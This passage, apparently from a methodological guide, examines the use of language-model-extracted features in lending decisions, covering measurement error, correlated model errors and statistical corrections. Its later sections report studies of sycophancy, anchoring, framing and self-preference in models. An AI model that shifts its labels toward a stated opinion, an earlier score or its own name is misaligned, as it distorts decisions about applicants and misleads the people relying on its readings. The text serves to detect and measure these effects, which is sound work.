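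At the 9% cutoff, however, the two methods approve the same 6,200 people and refuse the same 3,800. Compared with decisions based on perfect labels, both make the wrong decision on 1,400 applicants, refusing 600 who should be approved and approving 800 who have a 20% risk of default. Training makes the estimate for each group accurate but does not move a mislabelled person into the right group.

With a stricter cutoff of 6%, the trained model refuses everyone, because even the "stable" group defaults at 6.9%. It therefore misjudges all 6,000 applicants with stable incomes. The fixed rule still misjudges 1,400 applicants, but it accepts a group that is riskier than the lender intended. The two methods would differ in the same way at the original 9% cutoff if the extractor's specificity fell below about 0.51 with sensitivity unchanged, because the "stable" group's default rate would then exceed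 9%.

The trained model's estimates are right only while the mix of applicants stays the same. Suppose a recession halves the number of applicants with stable incomes to 3,000, and the extractor's error rates don't change. The extractor now labels 2,700 people "stable" correctly and 1,400 wrongly, and 10.1% of this combined group default. The model still estimates the group's default rate at 6.9% and approves everyone in it.

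A lender also loses the benefit of training if it trains the downstream model on underwriters' labels and then switches to the extractor for new applicants. The model will have learned the 5% and 20% figures, so it will make the same mistakes as the fixed rule.

Training the decision model on the extracted scores helps when those scores are consistently too high or too low. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that language models tended to mark grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did. If every score were half a point too low, a trained model would adjust for the shift, because it learns which outcomes go with the scores it receives. A fixed rule that requires a score of 3 would instead reject some people whom human raters would have passed.

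### Errors in one feature give weight to others

Most downstream models use several features, and random error in one of them changes how much the others seem to matter. Suppose half the applicants live in a northern district, where 80% have stable incomes, and half in a southern one, where 40% do. Loan default depends only on income stability, and the extractor is equally accurate in both districts.

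| Default rate among applicants who are | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Truly stable | 5% | 5% |
| Labelled stable | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Labelled not stable | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Truly not stable | 20% | 20% |

Knowing the district would not improve the predictions if the labels were perfect, but it does here because 25% of the "stable" labels in the south are wrong, compared with 5% in the north. A model trained on both the label and the district will therefore penalize southern applicants for the extractor's mistakes, including applicants whose incomes are stable and whose statements the extractor read correctly. This is a particular concern if district is also a proxy for a protected attribute.

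### When errors depend on the outcome

Extraction errors are often not random. People who are about to default have the most reason to write reassuringly, and an extractor might miss a contract's end date when confident language surrounds it. This would be *differential error*, because the error rate depends on the outcome the downstream model is meant to predict.

The table compares the extractor above with two that make differential errors. The second extractor mislabels half of the 800 people without stable incomes who will default, and the third mislabels half of the 300 people with stable incomes who will default. Neither mislabels anyone else.

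| Extractor | Accuracy | Default rate, labelled stable | Default rate, labelled not stable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.0 points |
| Random errors | 86% | 6.9% | 17.6% | 10.7 points |
| Misses half of the unstable defaulters | 96% | 10.9% | 11.1% | 0.2 points |
| Misses half of the stable defaulters | 98.5% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 20.3 points |

The 96% accurate extractor has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.90, so it is better than the 86% accurate one on both measures. But its label is nearly useless for predicting default. A trained model would refuse everyone, because both groups have default rates above the 9% cutoff. The fixed rule would approve 6,400 people and predict 320 defaults among them, but 700 would occur.

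The 98.5% accurate extractor has the opposite fault, making the feature look more predictive than true stability is. This could happen if staff added notes to old files after borrowers missed payments, and the extractor labels income as unstable because of those notes. New applicants' files have no such notes, so the extra predictive power would disappear once the system went live.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. A guarantee that every label is within some small distance of the value a human expert would give would limit the error in any later estimate, but the remaining label errors could still be related to other variables and bias the estimate. Labels are safe to use uncorrected in every possible analysis only if they match the expert's labels everywhere.

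For a label used as a feature, they split the coefficient in the later regression into two parts:

observed coefficient = shrinkage × true coefficient + leftover

The shrinkage is the *a* − *b* calculated above. The leftover is how much the label is related to the outcome for reasons other than the true feature, and it is zero when errors are random. For the 86% accurate extractor, the gap is 0.713 × 15 + 0 = 10.7 points. For the 96% accurate one, it is 0.94 × 15 − 13.9 = 0.2 points. High accuracy keeps the shrinkage close to 1, but it doesn't usefully limit the leftover.

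If the label is the outcome of the regression instead of a feature, the bias equals the coefficient from regressing the extractor's errors on the other variables. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates this case with 10,000 patients' notes, which three imaginary annotators search for signs that a new drug caused a bad reaction. The drug's true effect is a coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
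|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second annotator makes the drug look safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. In this simulation, the least accurate annotator's estimate is closer to the truth than either of theirs, though only slightly closer than the third's.

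To check for differential error, the lender should calculate the extractor's sensitivity and specificity separately for past borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted. The 96% accurate extractor would have a specificity of 100% among those who repaid and 50% among those who defaulted. The lender needs enough reference labels for defaulters, who are only 11% of applicants. The same comparison can reveal unequal error between groups such as men and women.

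### Features that share mistakes

The lender can extract several features so that no single mistake decides a case, but this works less well when one model reads them all from one document. A bad scan can corrupt every feature at once, and if the model misinterprets "zero-hours contract", it may get the type of job, the regularity of pay and the expected end date all wrong.

Suppose the lender asks three questions about income stability, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and all three answers are favourable. Before any answer, the odds that an applicant's income is stable are 6,000 to 4,000, or 1.5. A favourable answer is 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5 times as likely for a stable income as for an unstable one. A downstream model that treats the answers as independent, as the sepsis calculator in San Diego does for clinical signs, multiplies the odds by 4.5 three times:

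1.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 137, or a probability of 99.3%

If the three answers are always right or wrong together, the second and third add no information. The correct odds are 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, or a probability of 87.1%. The lender would think it was wrong about one such applicant in 140 when it was wrong about one in eight. A regression fitted to all three answers together would account for their overlap in past cases and avoid counting the same evidence three times, but it couldn't recover the information lost to a shared mistake.

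Another possible source of shared mistakes is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or text affects the ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay marking by how much the marks for different traits still moved together after allowing for the essay's real quality. On one set of essays, this residual halo had a median of 0.19 across the language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. The paper found no credible evidence that the models were worse than people, but it treats the question as unresolved because the figures depended heavily on how the ratings were calibrated.

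Using a different supplier's model for each feature should help, though it won't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed substantially more often, and two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A lender that picks the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

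### Equal scores, different errors

Two equally accurate models can't simply replace each other, because they share many mistakes but not all. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) and GPQA (448 questions). Pairs with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions, or 16% to 38% among models that scored above 60%.

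These ranges should narrow as models improve. Two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of questions. But even a few errors can make a feature useless, depending on which people they affect, as happened with the lender's 96% accurate extractor. Scores on general tests are also weak evidence of how well a model extracts features from loan documents, and models can disagree more when they rate something less clear-cut than a test answer. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and the correlation between their rankings averaged 0.52 but varied widely with what was being measured.

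Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with labels from eight language models in place of the original human ones. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Human markers' scores for the pupils' essays had given an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, so every model's scores indicated that the programme worked, but the largest estimate was 84% above the smallest. The estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human marks, although the highest correlation for any model was 0.73.

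The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels gave a difference of 0.24 in favour of good news, but labels from two of the eight models reversed its sign. Deciding whether a report attributes news to an official takes considerable interpretation, and pairs of annotators differed on 29% to 66% of the reports. The original labels came from crowd workers, so they may contain errors too. But because the models' results conflict, at least one model must be wrong.

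Changing the lender's model can change who gets a loan even if accuracy stays the same. Two extractors, or two versions of the same one, that each mislabel 1,400 applicants could label as many as 2,800 applicants differently.

### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for most tasks, and obtained 13 million labels.

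They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on each set of machine labels. They counted an error when the machine labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant, or reversed its direction.

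In a study by Baumann and colleagues, labels from GPT-4o, the best model tested, showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The study averages the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis, which gives an overall error risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was within 10% of its true size in only 2.7% of cases.

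Baumann and colleagues tested whether a label differs between two groups of texts, with the label as the outcome and group membership as the predictor. A lender deciding which features to keep would instead test whether an extracted label predicts default. For two yes-or-no variables, these tests are the same calculation, because a logistic regression gives the same odds ratio whichever variable is the outcome. A lender could therefore discard a useful feature or keep a useless one because of which language model it chose.

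The usual quality checks gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. Some labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion had no significant relationship with how well human annotators agreed, and a model could pass the alternative annotator test and still produce unreliable conclusions. The factors the researchers measured explained only about 15% of the variation in this risk. Of that explained variation, the task accounted for 21% and prompt style for less than 1%.

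Borderline results account for part of the 31%. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.049 and the machine labels give 0.051, the study counts a missed difference even though the two sets of labels hardly differ. Error rates approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but also stayed high far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking.

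The freedom to choose a model and prompt also makes it easy to manufacture a result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference in 70% of cases. A supplier that wants to show its feature predicts default could try prompts until one gives that result. The lender should therefore fix the model and prompt before it looks at repayment data, and ask suppliers to disclose every combination they tried. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) also recommends setting the required level of agreement with human labels in advance, based on what the later analysis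 needs.

### Correcting estimates with a few human labels

Reference labels can correct many of these errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a large number of machine labels with a small number of human ones. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumption about how the machine makes its errors. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies, writes out the version for an average, which in words is:

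corrected average = average of all machine labels + average of (human label − machine label) in the human-labelled sample

Suppose the lender wants to know what share of its 10,000 applicants have stable incomes.

1. The extractor labels every statement and marks 62% "stable".
2. Underwriters label a random sample of 500. They find 40 that the extractor wrongly called "stable" and 30 stable ones that it missed.
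3. The average difference between human and machine labels is (30 − 40) ÷ 500 = −0.02.
4. The corrected share is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60, which is the true figure.

An estimate from a real sample would not match the true value exactly, so the margin of error matters. The machine labels alone give 62% with a 95% margin of error of about 1 point, a narrow range that excludes the true value of 60%. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4.3 points, and the lender would need about 790 human labels to match the corrected estimate's margin.

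Poor machine labels can make the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. In this example, that would happen if the extractor were wrong about more than roughly a quarter of statements, because the correction would then add more noise than the machine labels removed. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the machine labels get. The less informative they are, the closer the estimate moves to the one based on the human labels alone.

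### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a closely related four-step method for regressions.

1. The researcher chooses documents for experts to label, giving each document a known chance π of selection. The chance can differ between documents but can't be zero for any of them.
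2. The researcher splits the documents into several parts. For each part, a statistical model learns from the expert labels in the other parts to predict the expert label, using the machine label and any other available information.
3. Each document receives an adjusted value. For a document that no expert has read, this is the prediction *g*. For one with an expert label *Y*, it is *g* + (*Y* − *g*) ÷ π.
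4. The researcher runs the regression on the adjusted values.

Dividing by π makes each expert-labelled document represent similar ones that nobody read. If the lender's underwriters read 5% of the statements, each one they read counts as 20. Any consistent error in the predictions also appears in the expert-labelled documents and cancels out, however biased the language model is.

Egami and colleagues ran a simulation with machine labels that were 90% accurate. Without a correction, 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. They then tested the correction method on 18 datasets. In one about misinformation, the machine labels were 78% accurate. The uncorrected estimate of how common misinformation is was off by 9 percentage points on average, and its intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate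 had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

Ludwig and colleagues describe a simpler version for the case where the label is the outcome. The researcher runs the regression on the machine labels, runs a second regression on the machine's errors in the human-labelled sample, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first. In tests on samples of 5,000 descriptions of US congressional bills, with human labels for 250, this correction removed nearly all the bias and always gave more precise estimates than the 250 human labels alone.

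Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they tested such corrections on their own tasks. The corrections reduced false discoveries, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by as much as 60 points compared with mixing human and machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the machine labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average. Ludwig and colleagues measured the average size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance. The tasks also differed, and a correction helps little when the machine labels are poor. Both results support paying for human labels first and then checking whether the machine labels narrow the interval.

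### A method without reference labels

Expert labels are expensive, and a lender may have none for some documents. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, August 2026) proposes an alternative. The method uses at least three imperfect labels for each document, for example from three different language models, and estimates their error rates from their pattern of agreement.

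Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, from "yes, yes, yes" to "no, no, no". The frequencies of the patterns must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the true share of "yes" cases and each model's sensitivity and false positive rate (1 − specificity). The researcher can solve for all seven, but needs one further assumption to distinguish "stable" from "not stable", such as that a chosen model outputs "yes" more often for true cases than for false ones.

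The next step converts each label into a number that is correct on average:

converted label = (label − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The lender's extractor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so a "stable" label becomes (1 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 1.14 and a "not stable" label becomes (0 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = −0.29. The converted labels average 1 over all truly stable applicants and 0 over all the others. Egami and Shin combine the converted labels from different models so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel, and use the result in the regression.

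The method depends on the models' errors being independent once the truth and the observed features of the document, such as its length, its language or a numerical representation of its content, are known. The models can all do worse on long statements, for example, as long as the analysis accounts for length. But if they share a mistake for a reason that nobody recorded, the method will overestimate their accuracy because they agree. In the extreme case where all three always give the same label, it would estimate that they made no errors and correct nothing.

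Ludwig and colleagues doubt that researchers can defend this kind of assumption, because language models learn from overlapping data. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and adding human annotators, even if their labels are imperfect. With four or more labels, a researcher can also test whether the patterns in the labels fit the assumption, although passing doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

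In a test on real data, the method's estimate was fairly close to the one from expert labels. The researchers used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how accusing prefecture officials of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported to higher authorities. Expert labels for every complaint gave a coefficient of −1.04.

| Method | Coefficient | How often the 95% interval contained −1.04 |
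|---|---|---|
| One language model's labels, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three models' labels, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The 86% is a large improvement on uncorrected labels but falls short of the promised 95%, probably because the errors were not fully independent. Two of the three models came from the GPT family. When Egami and Shin simulated labels with independent errors, the figure was 95%, compared with 2% for a majority vote among the same three labels.

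### What the corrections cannot do

All these methods correct averages and coefficients, but not the feature of a particular applicant. For example, suppose that in design-based supervised learning the predicted chance of a stable income is 0.87 for people labelled "stable", and underwriters read 5% of the statements. When they confirm a label, the adjusted value is 0.87 + 0.13 ÷ 0.05 = 3.47. When they overturn one, it is 0.87 − 0.87 ÷ 0.05 = −16.53. These values average out to the right answer over thousands of people, but they don't describe whether any one person's income is stable.

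Egami and colleagues designed their method for a fixed collection of documents that is available from the start. They exclude cases where individual classifications matter or where the population later changes. Both exclusions apply to a lender, which makes decisions about individuals and keeps receiving statements from new applicants.

The lender should not put corrected coefficients into its scoring model. A correction would recover the true default rates of 5% and 20%, but the model will score new applicants using the extractor's uncorrected labels, and the default rates for those labels are 6.9% and 17.6%. The corrected figures are useful for other questions, such as how many applicants really have stable incomes or how strongly stability affects default.

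The lender can estimate from a human-labelled sample that about 16% of people the extractor labels "not stable" have stable incomes. If the delivery driver gets that label, someone has to read her statement or ask for her payslips to find out whether she is one of them.

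## Test whether scores follow opinions and earlier scores

Suppose the underwriter who rereads the delivery driver's statement adds the note "Not convinced by this one" to the driver's file. The note contains no facts about the driver's income. If the extractor processes the file again and changes the label from "stable" to "not stable", it has been sycophantic, because it followed an opinion instead of the evidence.

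Most research on sycophancy concerns chatbots, where the opinion the model may follow is the user's. An extractor has no such user, but its input can still contain opinions. An applicant may call her income "completely secure", the lender may write "check this suspicious claim" in the prompt, or an earlier stage of the pipeline may leave a score in the file. These opinions and scores can appear without anyone planting text to manipulate the model, which is a separate problem.

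A slanted prompt is the same for every applicant, so if it pushes all readings the same way, a downstream model trained on those readings can adjust for it, at least until someone rewords the prompt. Opinions in the documents differ from one applicant to the next, so training cannot remove their effect. If people who are about to default write more reassuringly than others, an extractor that follows the writer's stance also makes differential errors, the kind that made the lender's 96% accurate extractor nearly useless.

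### The Pander Score

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how far a model's answers follow the user's apparent beliefs. They collected 349 propositions on subjects such as health, history and politics. For each one, two language models wrote about 32 prompts whose imagined authors ranged from sceptical to convinced. The same two models then acted as judges and estimated two probabilities: how strongly the prompt's author seems to believe the proposition (*v*), and how strongly the tested model's response supports it (*c*). For each proposition, the researchers fitted the regression

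logit(*c*) = α + β × logit(*v*) + error

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), also called the log-odds. On this scale, moving from 95% to 99% is a much larger step than moving from 50% to 55%, because it takes much more evidence. The intercept α is the support the model expresses when the user seems neutral, since logit(0.5) is 0. The slope β is the sensitivity to the user's stance. The Pander Score is the average slope across propositions, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that responses do not follow the user's stance, and a score of 20 means that they move about a fifth as far as the stance does.

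A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis is evidence. Botas and colleagues therefore chose propositions about which a user was unlikely to know anything the model did not. They told the models that wrote the prompts not to add new evidence, and dropped any prompt in which either of two judges found some. They also removed prompts that gave the model no reason to challenge a false premise, such as requests for help preparing one side of a debate.

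The researchers tested 18 models, first with conversational prompts and then with prompts that assign a task.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher for sycophancy when given a task than in conversation, including Claude Fable 5, which showed no detectable sycophancy in conversation. A good result from a chat test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under instructions.

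### Does this apply to documents?

The right-hand column is more relevant to the lender because an extraction prompt assigns a task. Applying those results to an extractor is still an inference, because in the study the person with the opinion also gave the instruction. The judges treated a belief that the user only reported, such as a friend's, as neutral, so the study did not test opinions in third-party documents.

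Sycophancy may be weaker in feature extraction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person claims produced more sycophancy than third-person ones. Some of the tasks in the Pander Score study also asked for a memo or a draft email, which a model will often write as if the premise of the request were true, whereas an extractor returns only a label or a number.

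*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about documents, from a hiring experiment in which language models rated answers to ten interview questions. Each answer came in a confident version and a hedged one of equivalent quality, and the models consistently rated the confident versions higher. In a loan statement, a hedge can be informative, since "I think my contract will be renewed" describes a less certain future than "my contract has been renewed". But "I think I started in 2022" and "I started in 2022" support the same start date, with only slightly less certainty in the hedged version.

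The size of the Pander Score is also uncertain. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every model's task score was 6 to 34 points higher than with Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A slope of 0.19 is therefore a reasonable value to try in a calculation, but the lender still needs to measure its own extractor's slope.

### How an opinion can change a loan decision

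Suppose that, for a statement without any opinion, the extractor returns a probability of 0.70 that income is stable. The lender weights its two default rates by this probability and gets 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 20% = 9.5%. This is above the 9% cutoff, so the lender refuses the loan.

Now the applicant adds a sentence saying she is 90% confident that her income is stable, without giving any facts. If the slope is 0.19, the calculation is as follows.

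1. The stance moves from 50% to 90%, or from 0 to 2.197 in log-odds.
2. The reading moves 0.19 times as far, which is 0.417.
3. The reading's log-odds rise from 0.847 to 1.264, which is a probability of 0.78.
4. The estimated risk becomes 0.78 × 5% + 0.22 × 20% = 8.3%, and the lender approves the loan.

The decision changes at a reading of 0.733, so the added confident sentence would get approval for anyone whose neutral reading was between about 0.64 and 0.73. An equally strong expression of doubt, perhaps from an officer, would cause a refusal for anyone between about 0.73 and 0.81. With GLM-5.2's slope of 0.70, the confident sentence would get approval for anyone above about 0.37.

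If the extractor returned only "stable" or "not stable", a move from 0.70 to 0.78 would probably leave the label unchanged. Labels are likely to change only for statements that the model scores near 0.5. Fewer applicants would be affected, but each changed label would change the estimated risk a lot, from 17.6% to 6.9% in the lender's trained model.

### Scores left by an earlier stage

People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models for a similar effect. The models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and a grade of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also said the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score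 at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

The experiment produced 185,271 valid scores. The extra lines lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models. Acceptance fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 for GPT-4.1 and 4 for DeepSeek-R1, while two of the Llama models showed no clear change. On one story that GPT-4.1 graded, a previous score of 3.9 lowered the grade about as much as a score of 1, so the model may have been responding to the record of a rejection rather than to the score itself. On another text, however, lower previous scores produced lower grades.

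The prompt added several details at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the score. The models also had no information showing that the score was random. A real previous score is usually informative, so some movement toward the one in the prompt would be reasonable.

A second experiment used real mistakes from an older classifier, which had sorted 441 messaging campaigns into compliant, drifting and prohibited and got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those 222 labels when it did not see the old label, but only 25 when it did. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label for the 219 campaigns that the classifier had got right lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. A lender that uses a second model to check the first should therefore hide the first model's answer from the second.

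Telling the model to ignore the earlier score is an easy alternative, but it worked in only some of the tests. Kapetanovic and colleagues compared two added instructions using GPT-4.1.

| Added instruction | Change in grade on one text when the prompt includes a previous score | Accuracy on 219 campaigns, without and with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 76.3% and 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | −0.63 | 68.0% and 62.6% |
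| Disregard earlier scores and metadata | −0.46 | 74.4% and 74.4% |

The warning prevented the loss of accuracy on these campaigns but did not help with the graded text. It was only partly effective on the 222 misclassified campaigns, where GPT-4.1 corrected 66 when it was not shown the old label and 50 when it was. Reasoning step by step did not reliably protect against anchoring in any of these tests.

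Other details about a document can also affect its score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Sets described to the model as "your own selection" averaged 4.9, and sets described as the work of "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them.

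Even a file name can change a model's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models grade four documents out of 10 and changed only the stated file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one document graded by Claude Sonnet 5.5 the gap between two names reached 0.85. Compared with the names of rival models, the name "Claude" raised Sonnet's grade for one document by 0.75 and lowered it for another by 0.56. The average across all four documents was a drop of only 0.10, which hid these larger effects. A lender whose staff save files under names like "smith_possible_fraud" should assume that the name can affect the label.

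### Slant in the question and the examples

The lender's prompt can favour an answer without stating an opinion. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine open models on legal, financial and medical cases. In one case, which experts had classified as a question about courts, someone wanted to sue a national chain after its local shop closed. When asking about such cases, the researchers named the right category, named a wrong one, or worded the question neutrally.

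On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 90% when the question named the right answer, and was between 28% and 61% when it named a wrong one. When a neutral question came with a fact chosen to favour a wrong answer, accuracy was between 67% and 85%. This is unexpectedly higher than for the neutral question alone, so the comparison needs some care, but it suggests that the question's wording matters more than slanted background. The models were small to medium-sized and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better.

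As Kim and colleagues note, a yes-or-no question cannot be fully neutral because it has to name one of the options. "Is this income stable?" names the favourable one. The lender can instead ask which value the statement supports: "stable", "not stable" or "cannot tell".

Worked examples in the prompt can also slant a model's judgments. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They varied how many of the prompt's four worked examples were marked "yes". Two people labelled the same 200 answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

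| Examples marked "yes" | Answers the model accepted | Answers accepted in the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 56.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% |

Sets of mostly positive examples raised the model's acceptance rate to about 30 percentage points above that of the reference labels, but sets of mostly negative examples did not lower it. On a second set of questions, the rise was about 20 points. With three positive examples, the model wrongly accepted 66 of the 87 answers it should have rejected, a specificity of 24%. With one of the balanced sets, it wrongly accepted 40, a specificity of 54%, which is still poor.

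Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned toward accepting, so positive examples reinforced that lean while negative ones had to overcome it. They did not test this explanation directly. The result also comes from one small model and a single set of examples for each direction of skew, and the mostly positive set contained a different mix of question types. Another model might lean toward rejecting. As a precaution, it takes little effort to use equal numbers of examples for each label and compare results across several different sets. The lender's definition already has one example for each of its three values.

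### When an opinion is evidence

An extractor that ignored every opinion would sometimes be wrong. An employer who writes "I expect to renew her contract" is giving an opinion, but the employer is also the person who will decide whether to renew it. An officer's impression may also be based on a conversation that the file does not record.

The lender can use its past files to estimate how informative such an opinion is. Suppose officers left a favourable note for 30% of applicants with stable incomes and 20% of those without. A favourable note is then 1.5 times as likely for applicants with stable incomes. For an applicant with a neutral reading of 0.70, the odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33, and the note raises them to 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, a probability of 0.78. The slope of 0.19 produced the same shift. That shift would be correct if the notes were this informative, but sycophantic if officers wrote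 favourable notes equally often for both groups.

The calculation works only if the note contains information that the statement lacks. An opinion that the officer formed by reading the same statement adds none.

An earlier score can be useful in the same way. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) asked language models to grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the grade that expert reviewers had given, Llama-3.1-405B matched that grade 84% of the time, up from 64% without it. Smaller models also improved. In a test that tried every possible suggested grade, the models returned the suggestion 32% of the time, so they did not simply copy it. Had they ignored it, the rate would have been about 25%. But a lender that already had a correct label would not need the extractor, and a lender with an unreliable label could not count on the same benefit.

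In many cases, the definition of a feature determines in advance whether a change in the label is an error. The lender defines "stable" by how long the income has lasted and whether it has a planned end. An applicant's confidence is irrelevant to both, so any effect it has on the label is an error. A vaguer feature such as "financial reliability" gives no basis for deciding whether the label should have changed.

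If the lender wants to use officers' opinions, it can store them as a separate feature. The downstream model can then learn from past outcomes how much weight to give them, and an applicant can see that an opinion counted against her. The lender would also need to check whether officers' opinions differ unfairly between groups.

### The stance test

The lender can measure sycophancy with a paired test that changes only the stated opinion. It should separately test each place where an opinion can enter.

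| Source of the stance | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "I consider my income secure." | "I worry about my income." |
| Officer's note | "Seems reliable to me." | "Not convinced by this one." |
| Lender's prompt | "Confirm that this income is stable." | "Check this suspicious claim of stable income." |
| Earlier stage | "Previous result: stable." | "Previous result: not stable." |

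Each statement also needs a neutral version without the added line. A person should check that the added lines contain no facts relevant to the definition. "I worry about my income because my manager has mentioned redundancies" would fail this check, and a model might be right to change its label in response. The check matters more for loan files than for the Pander Score, where the topics were chosen to leave little room for new evidence.

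The lender should run every version several times, because identical prompts can give different labels. Suppose 4 of 200 labels change between two identical runs, and 14 change between the favourable and unfavourable versions. About 10 of the changes are probably due to the stance. The lender should count changes in each direction and inspect the individual documents, since opposite effects can cancel in an average, as they did with Popov's file names. If no labels change in 200 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The test is more useful if it includes many applicants near the cutoff, because a small change in score is most likely to alter the decisions about them.

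For an extractor that returns probabilities, the lender can calculate a slope like the one in the Pander Score:

slope = [logit(reading 2) − logit(reading 1)] ÷ [logit(stance 2) − logit(stance 1)]

The result depends partly on people's estimates of how strong each stance is. Two simpler measures are the change in the reading's log-odds between the two versions and the number of applicants who move across the cutoff. A reading of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds, so the lender must first limit readings to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

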